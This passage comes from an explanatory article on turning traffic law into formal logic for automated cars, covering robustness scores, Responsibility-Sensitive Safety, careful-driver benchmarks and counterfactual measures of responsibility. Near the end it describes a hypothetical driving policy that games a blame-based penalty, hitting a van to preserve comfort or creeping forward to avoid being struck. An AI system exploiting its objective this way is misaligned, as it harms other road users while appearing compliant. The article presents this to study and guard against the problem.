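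$$\mathrm{G}\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in starts} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe distance}\big)$$

"Cut-in starts" means that a cut-in is happening now but was not happening one step earlier. The formula requires the automated car to be at a safe distance from any car ahead in the same lane, unless that car began to cut in during the past three seconds.

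### A verdict on six steps

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car, travelling at a steady 28 m/s, moves into its lane 12 metres ahead. The automated car slows to 26 m/s and lets the gap grow. The table shows the situation every two seconds, although a real monitor would check far more often.

| Time | Automated car's speed | Gap | Required distance | Margin | Does the rule apply? |
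|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 16 m | 16.7 m | −0.7 m | No, the other car is in the next lane |
| 2 s | 30 m/s | 12 m | 16.7 m | −4.7 m | No, the cut-in starts now |
| 4 s | 28 m/s | 10 m | 10.3 m | −0.3 m | No, the cut-in started 2 s ago |
| 6 s | 26 m/s | 12 m | 4.3 m | +7.7 m | Yes |
| 8 s | 26 m/s | 16 m | 4.3 m | +11.7 m | Yes |
| 10 s | 26 m/s | 20 m | 4.3 m | +15.7 m | Yes |

The car complies because the margin is positive at each of the three steps where the rule applies, and the exception covers the shortfalls at 2 and 4 seconds. Without the exception, the car would have broken the rule because of what another driver did.

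A yes-or-no verdict does not show how close the car came to a violation. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) applies the same kind of operators to measured quantities such as speed and distance, and it can return a signed number called the *robustness*. For a single comparison, the robustness is the margin in the table. The other rules build on it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{rob}(\neg A) &= -\mathrm{rob}(A)\\
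\mathrm{rob}(A \wedge B) &= \min\big(\mathrm{rob}(A),\, \mathrm{rob}(B)\big)\\
\mathrm{rob}(A \vee B) &= \max\big(\mathrm{rob}(A),\, \mathrm{rob}(B)\big)\\
\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{G}\,A) &= \min \text{ of } \mathrm{rob}(A) \text{ over all steps}
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathrm{F}$ takes the maximum over the steps instead. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of $-\mathrm{rob}(A)$ and $\mathrm{rob}(B)$.

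Being in a lane has no natural margin in metres. One simple convention gives such predicates the value $+\infty$ when they are true and $-\infty$ when they are false. The condition before the arrow is false in the first three rows, so each of those rows scores $+\infty$. The last three rows score their margins, and $\mathrm{G}$ picks the smallest:

$$\min(\infty,\ \infty,\ \infty,\ 7.7,\ 11.7,\ 15.7) = 7.7 \text{ m}$$

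A positive robustness means the car complied. *μDrive* (2024), a system for user-controlled automated driving, treats zero or less as a violation and a lower positive value as a sign that a violation is closer. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), counts the ability to measure robustness as an advantage of temporal logic. Robustness is also useful in training because it usually changes gradually as the car's behaviour changes.

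However, the number reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is one metre too close for an instant gets the same score as one that is one metre too close for an hour. An engineer who joins this rule to a speed limit with "and" also has to rescale the two, because the minimum would otherwise compare metres with metres per second, and the choice of scale affects which rule determines the score.

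The verdict also depends heavily on the reaction time. At 6 seconds the car is 12 metres behind another at 94 km/h, a gap of less than half a second, which many passengers would find alarming. With a reaction time of one second instead of 0.3, the required distance at that point is 22.5 metres and the robustness falls to −10.5 metres, so the same driving breaks the rule.

### What a mathematical proof covers

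Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues formalised the StVO's overtaking rules in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The team, which included legal scholars, separated the work into two tasks. *Codification* turns the legal sentence into a formula but leaves terms such as "safe distance" undefined. *Concretisation* then defines each term in measurable quantities, which the team considered harder.

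The safe-distance rule shows why a proof is useful. If the car behind has stronger brakes, it can hit the car ahead while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back, because it keeps its speed during its reaction time while the other car is already slowing. Comparing stopping points is therefore not enough. Rizaldi and colleagues worked through five cases and proved that their checker approves a distance exactly when no collision can follow under the assumed braking and reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues could use this simpler comparison because they assumed that the car ahead always brakes harder.

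Isabelle also generated the code for the monitor, which removes one source of programming errors. The team tried the code on a single simulated overtaking manoeuvre, using ordinary computer arithmetic instead of the exact real numbers in the proof.

The simulated car kept a safe distance when it pulled out and when it returned, but it failed the rule about when to return. The StVO tells the driver to move back to the right lane "as soon as possible", which the team wrote as

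$$\mathrm{G}(\text{merging} \Leftrightarrow \text{safe to return})$$

This requires the car to start moving back at the very step when there is enough room. The simulated car had enough room before it moved, so it broke the rule. The team then tried a weaker version, which lets the car merge only if it is safe to return, and the car passed. But a car would also pass if it stayed in the left lane for the rest of its journey, which the sentence is meant to prevent.

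The metric formula $\mathrm{G}(\text{safe to return} \Rightarrow \mathrm{F}_{[0,5]}\,\text{merging})$ offers a compromise by giving the car five seconds to start moving back. The five-second limit isn't in the StVO, though. The proof assistant can establish that the code matches the definition, but a lawyer or a court has to decide whether defining the rule with that limit is faithful to the law.

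### How human drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, almost all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. Each recording lasted several seconds. Of the vehicles, 62.9% kept a safe distance throughout, 77.9% kept to the speed limit and 94.9% never braked unnecessarily. Only 36.6% obeyed every rule tested.

The failure rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so very few vehicles can have broken more than one. The drivers who followed too closely were therefore mostly different from those who drove too fast.

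Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, on U-turns and reversing, and on forming an emergency lane in a traffic jam, but none of them stopped or turned round, and there was no jam. These results suggest the formulas do not raise false alarms in ordinary traffic, but they give no evidence that the formulas would catch a real offence.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, measured violations as a share of time, using recordings of two places where traffic merges, one in Germany and one in China. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German recording and about 4% in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The researchers found many more safe-distance violations than an earlier study had, and attributed the difference to their including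 a reaction time, which they set at one second.

It is hard to say how much of this driving was illegal. The speeding figure is fairly reliable, because the limit comes from a sign or a statute. The distance figures depend on assumed braking and reaction times, and a court might accept a gap that violates the formula. Either way, a policy that perfectly imitated these drivers would break the formalised rules about as often as they did.

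### Legal words without a number

Unnecessary braking is harder to formalise than it seems. In the 2020 rules, a car with no vehicle ahead brakes unnecessarily if it slows by more than 2 m/s². With a vehicle ahead at a safe distance, it may brake up to 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle. A car that brakes sharply for a deer on an empty motorway therefore violates the rule, because the formula includes only other vehicles as a reason to brake.

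The printed definition also appears to contain a mistake. It joins "the car is slowing" to the remaining conditions with "if … then" where it needs "and". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so read literally, the definition counts every car at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily. The 94.9% compliance rate shows that the software did not work this way. A lawyer who approved the everyday-language version of the rule would probably not have caught the error.

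Two teams can also interpret the same sentence differently. The StVO requires drivers to travel only at a speed that leaves them in constant control of the vehicle. Esterle and colleagues treat a car as out of control when it accelerates, brakes or turns harder than its tyres' grip on the road allows. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) replaces the phrase with a speed below the maximum limit. A car that slides on ice while travelling below the speed limit would violate the first interpretation but satisfy the second.

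Courts have settled some of these questions. The StVO allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, and a German court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars and used 10 km/h for them too. Courts have also ruled that passing a vehicle is enough to count as overtaking. Rizaldi and colleagues' 2017 definition required a lane change, a pass and a return, so it did not cover a driver who passes on the right without changing lanes.

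The law itself is sometimes inconsistent. Traffic on a motorway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time. According to Esterle and colleagues, the StVO does not list the second rule as an exception to the first. When cars collide while merging this way, courts often divide the blame. A program that must satisfy both formulas may have no permissible action unless someone ranks them.

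Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that automated vehicles make precise rules practical because they record what happens around them. That is true of following distance. But vague wording also lets a rule cover situations its drafters never thought of, such as the deer, and better recordings do not replace that flexibility.

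The thresholds come mostly from engineers. Maierhofer and colleagues label theirs "user-defined". A car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are driving at 10 km/h or less, and it impedes traffic if it drives at least 54 km/h below the speed it could reasonably choose. The public had no vote on these numbers, but a regulator can object to a reaction time of 0.3 seconds in a published table much more easily than to a behavior encoded across the parameters of a neural network. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *No More Traffic Tickets* for keeping traffic rules explicit and in one place, because they are often scattered through the software of today's vehicles. They also argue that an operator can fully control compliance unless other road users break the rules. This is plausible for rules with settled definitions, but much less so for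 a duty whose meaning a court will decide after a collision.

### City streets and automatic translation

Most of the early formulas cover motorways, which have no pedestrian crossings. In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to German junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They gave each traffic sign a priority value for each direction of travel. A car going straight ahead on a priority road gets 5, a car at a give-way sign gets 2 and a car at a stop sign gets 1, and the car with the higher value goes first. To keep the task manageable, they assumed an unobstructed view and left out pedestrians and cyclists, so these formulas don't specify what a car must do when a child is at a crossing.

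Writing every rule by hand is slow, and the work must be redone when the law changes or the car crosses a border. Several teams have therefore tried to automate the translation with language models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The researchers instructed the model to identify who must do what, then describe the traffic scene, and only then write the code. People checked the results by hand and judged 15 of the 20 correct.

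With worked examples instead of the staged instructions, the model got 12 right. The two methods disagreed on only five rules, and the staged instructions did better on four of them, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. In one rule, a lane was for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left, but the version based on examples used "and". The model also tended to translate "safe distance" as a predicate named `safe_distance` with no number attached. This is faithful to the law, but a car cannot use it. A rule to stop until the light turns green became a simple ban, because ordinary Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". Better models can correct the first kind of error, and a temporal logic can correct the last. But a model that supplied the missing number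 would be making a legal decision. Manas and colleagues avoided this in their 50-rule dataset by having people replace vague phrases before the rules went to the language model, which removed the most contentious part of the task.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* works with a much larger body of law, 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and standards. It first matches each provision to features of the road and traffic, then uses a small language model to extract what the car must and must not do. Measured against requirements that people had derived, the results scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 is a perfect match. The same model without this help scored 0.23 and 0.15. These scores measure shared words rather than legal accuracy, so a requirement with "left" in place of "right" would lose very little.

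The paper also describes a field test of 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic. A monitor compared their trajectories with the derived requirements in 15 urban scenarios. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, so even imperfect translations of traffic rules can help reveal serious failures.

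### Intentions and imperfect sensors

Some rules depend on what a driver is about to do. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 Prolog rules for automated cars. The car submits lists of its beliefs and intentions and receives a list of actions that it "must" or "should" take. For example, a car that believes the light is red and intends to approach it must stop at the line.

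A conventional planner can provide such a list because it chooses a manoeuvre before it computes a path. A learned policy that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not represent an intended manoeuvre separately, so an engineer would have to infer one from the route or the planned trajectory. An investigator with only a recording of the car's movements has the same difficulty.

Under the German motorway rules, an automated car may not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle on the slip road ahead is about to join. The formula defines "about to join" with the operator $\mathrm{F}$, which makes the condition true if the vehicle joins later in the recording. This works well for checking a drive afterwards. While driving, the car has to predict whether the other vehicle will join, and a wrong prediction can make it break the rule even though it acted on its best estimate.

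Collenette and colleagues also tested a simulated car that obeyed every "must" and ignored every "should". It stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car, and turned right across oncoming traffic without leaving enough room. They judged that it would fail a driving test. Its "musts" included the legal duty to be considerate, but nobody had defined what that meant.

Every predicate also depends on what the car perceives. In the six-step example, overestimating the other car's speed by 1 m/s makes the required distance about 2.7 metres too short. An error of 3 m/s makes it about 8.4 metres too short, which is more than the 7.7-metre margin. Robustness helps with such errors because an engineer can require a margin larger than the likely error. It does not help if the car places the other vehicle in the wrong lane, because the rule then no longer applies. The robustness becomes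 infinite even though the car may be only a few metres behind the other vehicle.

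## Defining responsibility for harm

A rule monitor lists each vehicle's violations, but these lists are not enough to determine who is responsible for a collision. One driver may have broken a rule that had nothing to do with the crash, while the other broke no rules but had time to stop. Assigning responsibility requires a definition of it, and researchers have proposed several that a computer can evaluate.

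A single collision makes the definitions easier to compare. An automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A van travelling at the same speed in the next lane moves into the car's lane 40 metres ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop. One second after the van starts braking, the car brakes at 4 m/s². Measured from when the van starts braking, the car needs 70 metres to stop but has only 65, the original 40-metre gap plus the 25 metres the van covers while braking. The car hits the van at about 23 km/h.

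### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known definition comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and required responses. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* a collision and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not aim to keep the car out of every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it.

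RSS formalises five rules of thumb. A driver should not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when nobody has given it. Drivers should also take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane is

$$d = \max\left(0,\ v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

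Here $v$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to $a$ in that time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the car behind is speeding up. Apart from the acceleration, the calculation is the same as for the safe distance in the German motorway rule.

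Suppose that $\rho$ is 1 second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². With both vehicles at 20 m/s, the safe gap is

$$20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5\ \text{m}$$

When the gap falls below $d$, the car behind must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance for cars in neighbouring lanes, where the proper response is to stop moving towards each other. Two cars are in danger only if both distances are too short, and the one that became too short last determines the response. The car moving across must stop doing so if that was the sideways distance, and the car behind must brake if it was the distance along the road.

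Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that cars on a road with parallel lanes never collide if all of them respond properly. Each time a safe situation becomes dangerous, the proper response prevents contact until the situation is safe again, and the argument repeats. Therefore, if two cars collide, at least one of them did not respond properly and is responsible. Unlike Rizaldi and Althoff's formulas, this definition of responsibility does not count a car as a violator merely because another car drove into it.

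In the van collision, the van needed a gap of 56.5 metres but moved across with only 40. The distance along the road was already too short while the two vehicles were in separate lanes, so the sideways move created the danger. The van is responsible because it should have stopped moving across and did not. The automated car was not moving sideways, so its basic proper response did not require it to do anything.

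If $b_{\min}$ is 6 m/s² instead, the safe gap shrinks to 36.3 metres and the van's lane change becomes legitimate. The situation becomes dangerous only when the van brakes, and the automated car then has one second to respond before it must brake at 6 m/s² or harder. It braked at 4 m/s², so it is now responsible for the collision, although both vehicles behaved exactly as before.

The table adds the sample values published in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), a logician's introduction to the model, and the values that Maierhofer and colleagues chose for German motorways.

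| Values | $\rho$ | $a$ | $b_{\min}$ | $b_{\max}$ | Safe gap at 20 m/s | Responsible for the collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | Van |
| Harder required braking | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | Automated car |
| Hasuo's sample | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m | Automated car |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | 0 | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 7.0 m | Automated car |

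A manufacturer that promises stronger brakes or faster reactions takes on more responsibility, because other drivers may legitimately cut in closer. That is fair if the promise is public. But a manufacturer that chooses its own parameters can reduce its responsibility by promising less.

### Who sets the parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this and argued that regulation should set the values. They describe a trade-off. If $b_{\max}$ is too low, the car ahead may brake harder than the formula allows for, and the proof no longer applies. If $b_{\max}$ is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow.

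In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that such models should make about other road users. Hasuo counts it among the most notable standardisation efforts in which people have advocated RSS. The standard lists the quantities that a model has to bound, such as the braking of the car ahead, but does not give values for the bounds.

Regulators have already set a following distance for automated lane-keeping on motorways. The 2021 text of UN Regulation No. 157 requires a gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, according to the copy on the legal database Lexploria. At that speed, RSS requires about 44 metres with the first set of values and 29 with the second.

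The most detailed criticism of the parameters came from a project funded by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined what a car would have to know to apply the formula on a real road. The car cannot detect whether the driver ahead has fitted better brakes or tyres. Its own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. A slope or a bend reduces the braking available, and one car's tyres may be on cleared tarmac while the other's are on ice.

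Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s under various conditions. It was 1.4 metres when the car behind had excellent grip and the car ahead could barely brake, about 40 metres when both could brake fairly well, and 727 metres when the car behind was on ice and the car ahead was not. A car that always kept the worst-case gap would leave more than half a kilometre in front of it, even on a dry summer day.

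Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own limits, and have the car work out which set it is in. The proof then holds within each set. They acknowledge that this moves the uncertainty into the choice of set. It also makes collisions harder to investigate, because the verdict may depend on whether the road was "damp" or "icy" under one wheel.

The project also found that the formula misses the mid-braking collisions, covered by Rizaldi and colleagues' five cases, in which the car behind has the better brakes. The RSS proof assumes that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, so this omission is a limit on the proof's scope, not an error. Koopman and colleagues add the missing term. They also list a sudden cut-in among the events that may violate the model's assumptions, since a car that has just lost its safe gap also loses the guarantee that depended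 on it.

### Comparison with a careful driver

Under the second approach, responsibility depends on whether a competent and careful human in the automated car's place would have avoided the crash, rather than on formulas for both vehicles. Regulation No. 157 includes two computer models of such a driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, these models separate preventable scenarios, in which the automated system should avoid an accident, from the rest.

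In the first model described in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024), the simulated driver begins to perceive a cut-in when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds. But the driver brakes for a cut-in only if the time to collision is under two seconds.

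That last condition could change the verdict in the van collision. The vehicles start at the same speed, so the time to collision does not drop below two seconds until about 1.7 seconds after the van begins to brake. A modelled driver who waits this long needs 67 metres to stop and hits the van at about 20 km/h, so the collision would count as unpreventable and the automated car would be excused. But a driver with the same reaction time and braking who responded to the van's brake lights would stop in 55 metres, with 10 metres to spare. The regulation treats a braking vehicle ahead as a separate scenario, so the verdict may depend on which scenario an examiner assigns the collision to.

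Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The team reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

The first model crashed in three of the 38 events. It did not brake in four, and in the other 34 it usually braked later than the human had, with a median delay of half a second. Its reaction time stays the same however quickly the other car moves across, and all three crashes involved fast lane changes. The second model, which brakes in proportion to the threat, never crashed. But it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

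The comparison favored the humans because the sample included only events in which they had avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues think this hardly matters, since only three of the 685 initial events were crashes. The drivers were also young, and the team considers them closer to average than to careful, which makes the first model's three crashes more worrying. A regulator that relied on this model might excuse a system for a crash that ordinary people avoid. The second model may instead label a crash preventable when even a careful human would have seen no reason to brake.

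Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how this model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), sets the standard that new software must meet. Unlike the first UN model, NIEON responds faster when the surprising event unfolds faster. Waymo can make it stricter by changing one constant, and uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. In each group of scenarios, new software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. A collision with a child counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian.

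Waymo also simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The model of an attentive driver prevented 10 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 12 and reduced the risk by 93%. A difference of two collisions is too small to show that the system is better, but the model is a demanding standard because it prevented most of the collisions.

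These tests cover only conflicts that somebody else starts, so, like Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica, they leave out how the car was driving beforehand. The company also chooses the constant that sets how good the imaginary driver is.

The proposed UN guidance favours no single method of comparison and would leave much of that choice to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would have to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, allow for national differences, and select and process data on human drivers appropriately. The guidance was still a draft when UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) announced that a refined version would go to the responsible working party in September. If the wording is kept, two manufacturers could both follow the guidance and still reach opposite verdicts on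 the van collision.

### Dividing responsibility by what would have happened

Neither approach so far assigns shares of responsibility, although either party could have prevented the van collision. The van could have stayed in its lane, or the automated car could have braked at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4 and stopped about half a metre short.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure degrees of responsibility from such counterfactuals. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

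$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. Suppose that two illegally parked lorries each hide a child from an approaching car. Moving one lorry makes no difference, because the other still blocks the view. Once one has gone, though, everything depends on the other, so $k$ is 1 and each driver's degree of responsibility is one half.

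In the van collision, $k$ is 0 for both parties, because a change by either one alone would have prevented the crash. Both therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1. This matches the intuition that each could have prevented the crash, but an insurer cannot use these values to decide how much each party should pay.

Research on decisions by several agents often divides responsibility for harm using the *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory. Each party's share is the harm its mistake adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could have made their mistakes. The crash required both the van's lane change and the automated car's weak braking, so whichever mistake comes second adds all the harm. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each party's share is one half.

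Both calculations need a description of what the party should have done instead. The automated car's braking contributed to the crash if the alternative is braking at 4.5 m/s², but not if it is 4.3 m/s², because the car would still have hit the van. If the alternative is not making the trip, every trip contributes to any collision along the way. A counterfactual measure therefore still needs a separate standard of care, perhaps from RSS or a reference driver.

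Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent thought possible when it acted. If the automated car assigned a 20% probability to the van stopping suddenly, and harder braking would have mattered only in that case, its blame is 0.2. This definition seems reasonable for a human who had no warning, but for a learned policy it would reward poor prediction, since a car that never predicts that others will brake would never be to blame. An investigator should instead use the probability that a competently designed system would have assigned.

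### Learning how much each driver gives way

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, tried to find the shares in traffic recordings. Their method starts from a *control barrier function* $h$, a number that is zero or more when the situation is safe. To keep it from becoming negative, the vehicles must together satisfy

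$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. The safety margin may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it has to shrink.

Two drivers who cannot talk to each other need to know how much of this each must provide. The *responsibility-aware* version gives driver $i$ a separate condition:

$$e_i + \frac{1}{2}\left(\alpha h + e_0\right) - \gamma_i \ge 0, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0$$

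Here $e_i$ is the rate at which driver $i$'s steering, braking or acceleration changes $h$, and $e_0$ is the rate at which $h$ would change if neither driver did anything. A positive $\gamma_i$ assigns driver $i$ more than an equal share of the work, and a negative one assigns less. The two conditions add up to the original one, so the margin stays at zero or above if both drivers satisfy their conditions.

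Cosner and colleagues define $h$ as the closest the vehicles would come within the next second if both kept their speed and heading, minus 0.4 metres. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Two seconds after the van starts braking, it is travelling at 4 m/s and the automated car, 26 metres behind it, at 16 m/s. In one second the gap would shrink by 12 metres, so $h$ is $26 - 12 - 0.4 = 13.6$ metres. The middle term is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 13.6 - 12) = -2.6$.

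With an equal split, the automated car has to brake at 2.6 m/s² or harder, and it is braking at 4 m/s². The van would have to accelerate at 2.6 m/s² but is braking at 8 m/s², so only the van violates its condition. Suppose instead that drivers normally expect more of the car behind, so that $\gamma$ is 2 for the automated car and −2 for the van. The automated car then has to brake at 4.6 m/s² or harder, and both vehicles violate their conditions. Unlike the RSS parameters, $\gamma$ can vary with the scene.

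The team trained a neural network to estimate $\gamma$ from the vehicles' positions and speeds and a map-like image of the scene. They used the Boston recordings in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and left out pedestrians. The trained network usually assigned more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and it made a car waiting at a junction responsible for not interfering with one already crossing.

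The researchers then used the conditions to correct a simulated driver in 120 ten-second scenarios. The driver imitated humans but accelerated by an extra 1 m/s², so that it would need correcting. They compared the learned shares with an equal split and with a worst-case rule, under which the car must stay safe whatever anyone else does.

| Measure | Worst case | Equal split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
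| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Distance covered (relative measure) | 290 | 309 | 308 |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Recorded human driving that broke the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

With the learned shares, the car was as safe as under the worst-case rule and drove almost as far as under the equal split. But 0.83% and 2.50% are only one and three of the 120 scenarios, so the safety result may be luck. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that real drivers broke the learned rule slightly more often than the equal split, even though the network had learned from people like them.

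Cosner and colleagues also analysed two crashes. In one, which resembles the van collision, a car turned onto a road in front of another car that kept accelerating. The turning car had more responsibility at first, but the shares then evened out, and the car behind violated its condition by much more just before impact. The researchers concluded that the car behind was ultimately culpable, although the turn had been irresponsible. They call this interpretation subjective and one of several possible.

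A deeper problem is that responsibility depends on what drivers owe one another, which recordings of their behavior don't show. The researchers assume that every recorded driver met the condition for some value of $\gamma$, and they choose the highest $\gamma$ consistent with the recordings. A driver who usually brakes to let others in therefore gets a high share, and one who usually pushes in gets a low share. A network trained on traffic like that in Esterle and colleagues' recordings, where drivers often cut in too closely, could learn to treat making room as the follower's duty. Using that network to assess a crash would then hold the follower to that standard.

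Custom has some merit as a standard for responsibility, because drivers rely on each other's habits and a car that ignores them may cause crashes while acting within its rights. Courts also accept custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few in the trade carried them, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

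Cosner and colleagues acknowledge a more technical form of the same problem in their method, which is that a recording does not show whether a driver slowed down out of duty or to look for a parking space. The learned shares are best used to predict who will give way. Another source is needed to decide who *should*, and the team suggests adding explicit traffic rules in future work.

### A blameless policy can still crash

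Suppose an engineer trains a policy with a penalty for every collision it is responsible for under the basic RSS rules, and a small reward for comfort. With the first set of parameters, the policy is not penalized for the van collision. Braking at 4.5 m/s² would prevent the collision but reduce comfort slightly, so the highest-scoring policy hits the van.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this objection with their fifth rule. If another driver has failed to respond properly and the car has a legal evasive manoeuvre available, that manoeuvre becomes part of the car's own proper response. To find one, the car assumes that the other driver will keep braking or accelerating as they are now. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision under that assumption, end in a safe situation, keep within set limits on acceleration, and not break the car's duties to anyone else.

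Under this rule, the automated car's gentle braking would not have been excusable. The limits allow it to brake at up to 8 m/s², which would have stopped it after 45 metres even with the one-second delay. Both vehicles failed to respond properly, so both are responsible. The reply succeeds in this case, as long as the engineer includes both the distance formula and the fifth rule in the cost function.

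RSS works less well before a situation becomes dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A careful driver who saw a child bouncing a ball at that kerb would slow down anyway. RSS requires evasive action only once the situation is dangerous, when the car may only be able to reduce the speed of impact. RSS has a separate rule for places with limited view, but it doesn't apply here because the child is clearly visible.

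RSS also considers vehicles in pairs, so it covers only crashes that involve the car itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of it into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. They describe a car that brakes repeatedly, causing the driver behind to brake and a third driver to run into the second. The first car could have avoided contributing to the crash, but RSS does not require it to. In their logic, choosing not to refrain from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between others.

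Mobileye's researchers could correctly reply that, under RSS, the third driver was too close and is responsible for the crash. But the injured people would have been better off if the first car had braked less. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left the fifth rule out of their analysis because they found it too vague. The original paper's version would not have helped, since it requires the car to avoid only its own collisions with other road users.

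If every collision counted equally, the policy would be penalized when another driver hit the car at a red light, and it might learn to avoid such places or creep forward to escape. A better penalty would count each collision that the car could have prevented by any reasonable and legal action, including slowing down earlier, regardless of who made the first mistake. An investigator could still use the narrower definition of responsibility to decide who pays.

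## Ranking rules and dividing risk when duties conflict

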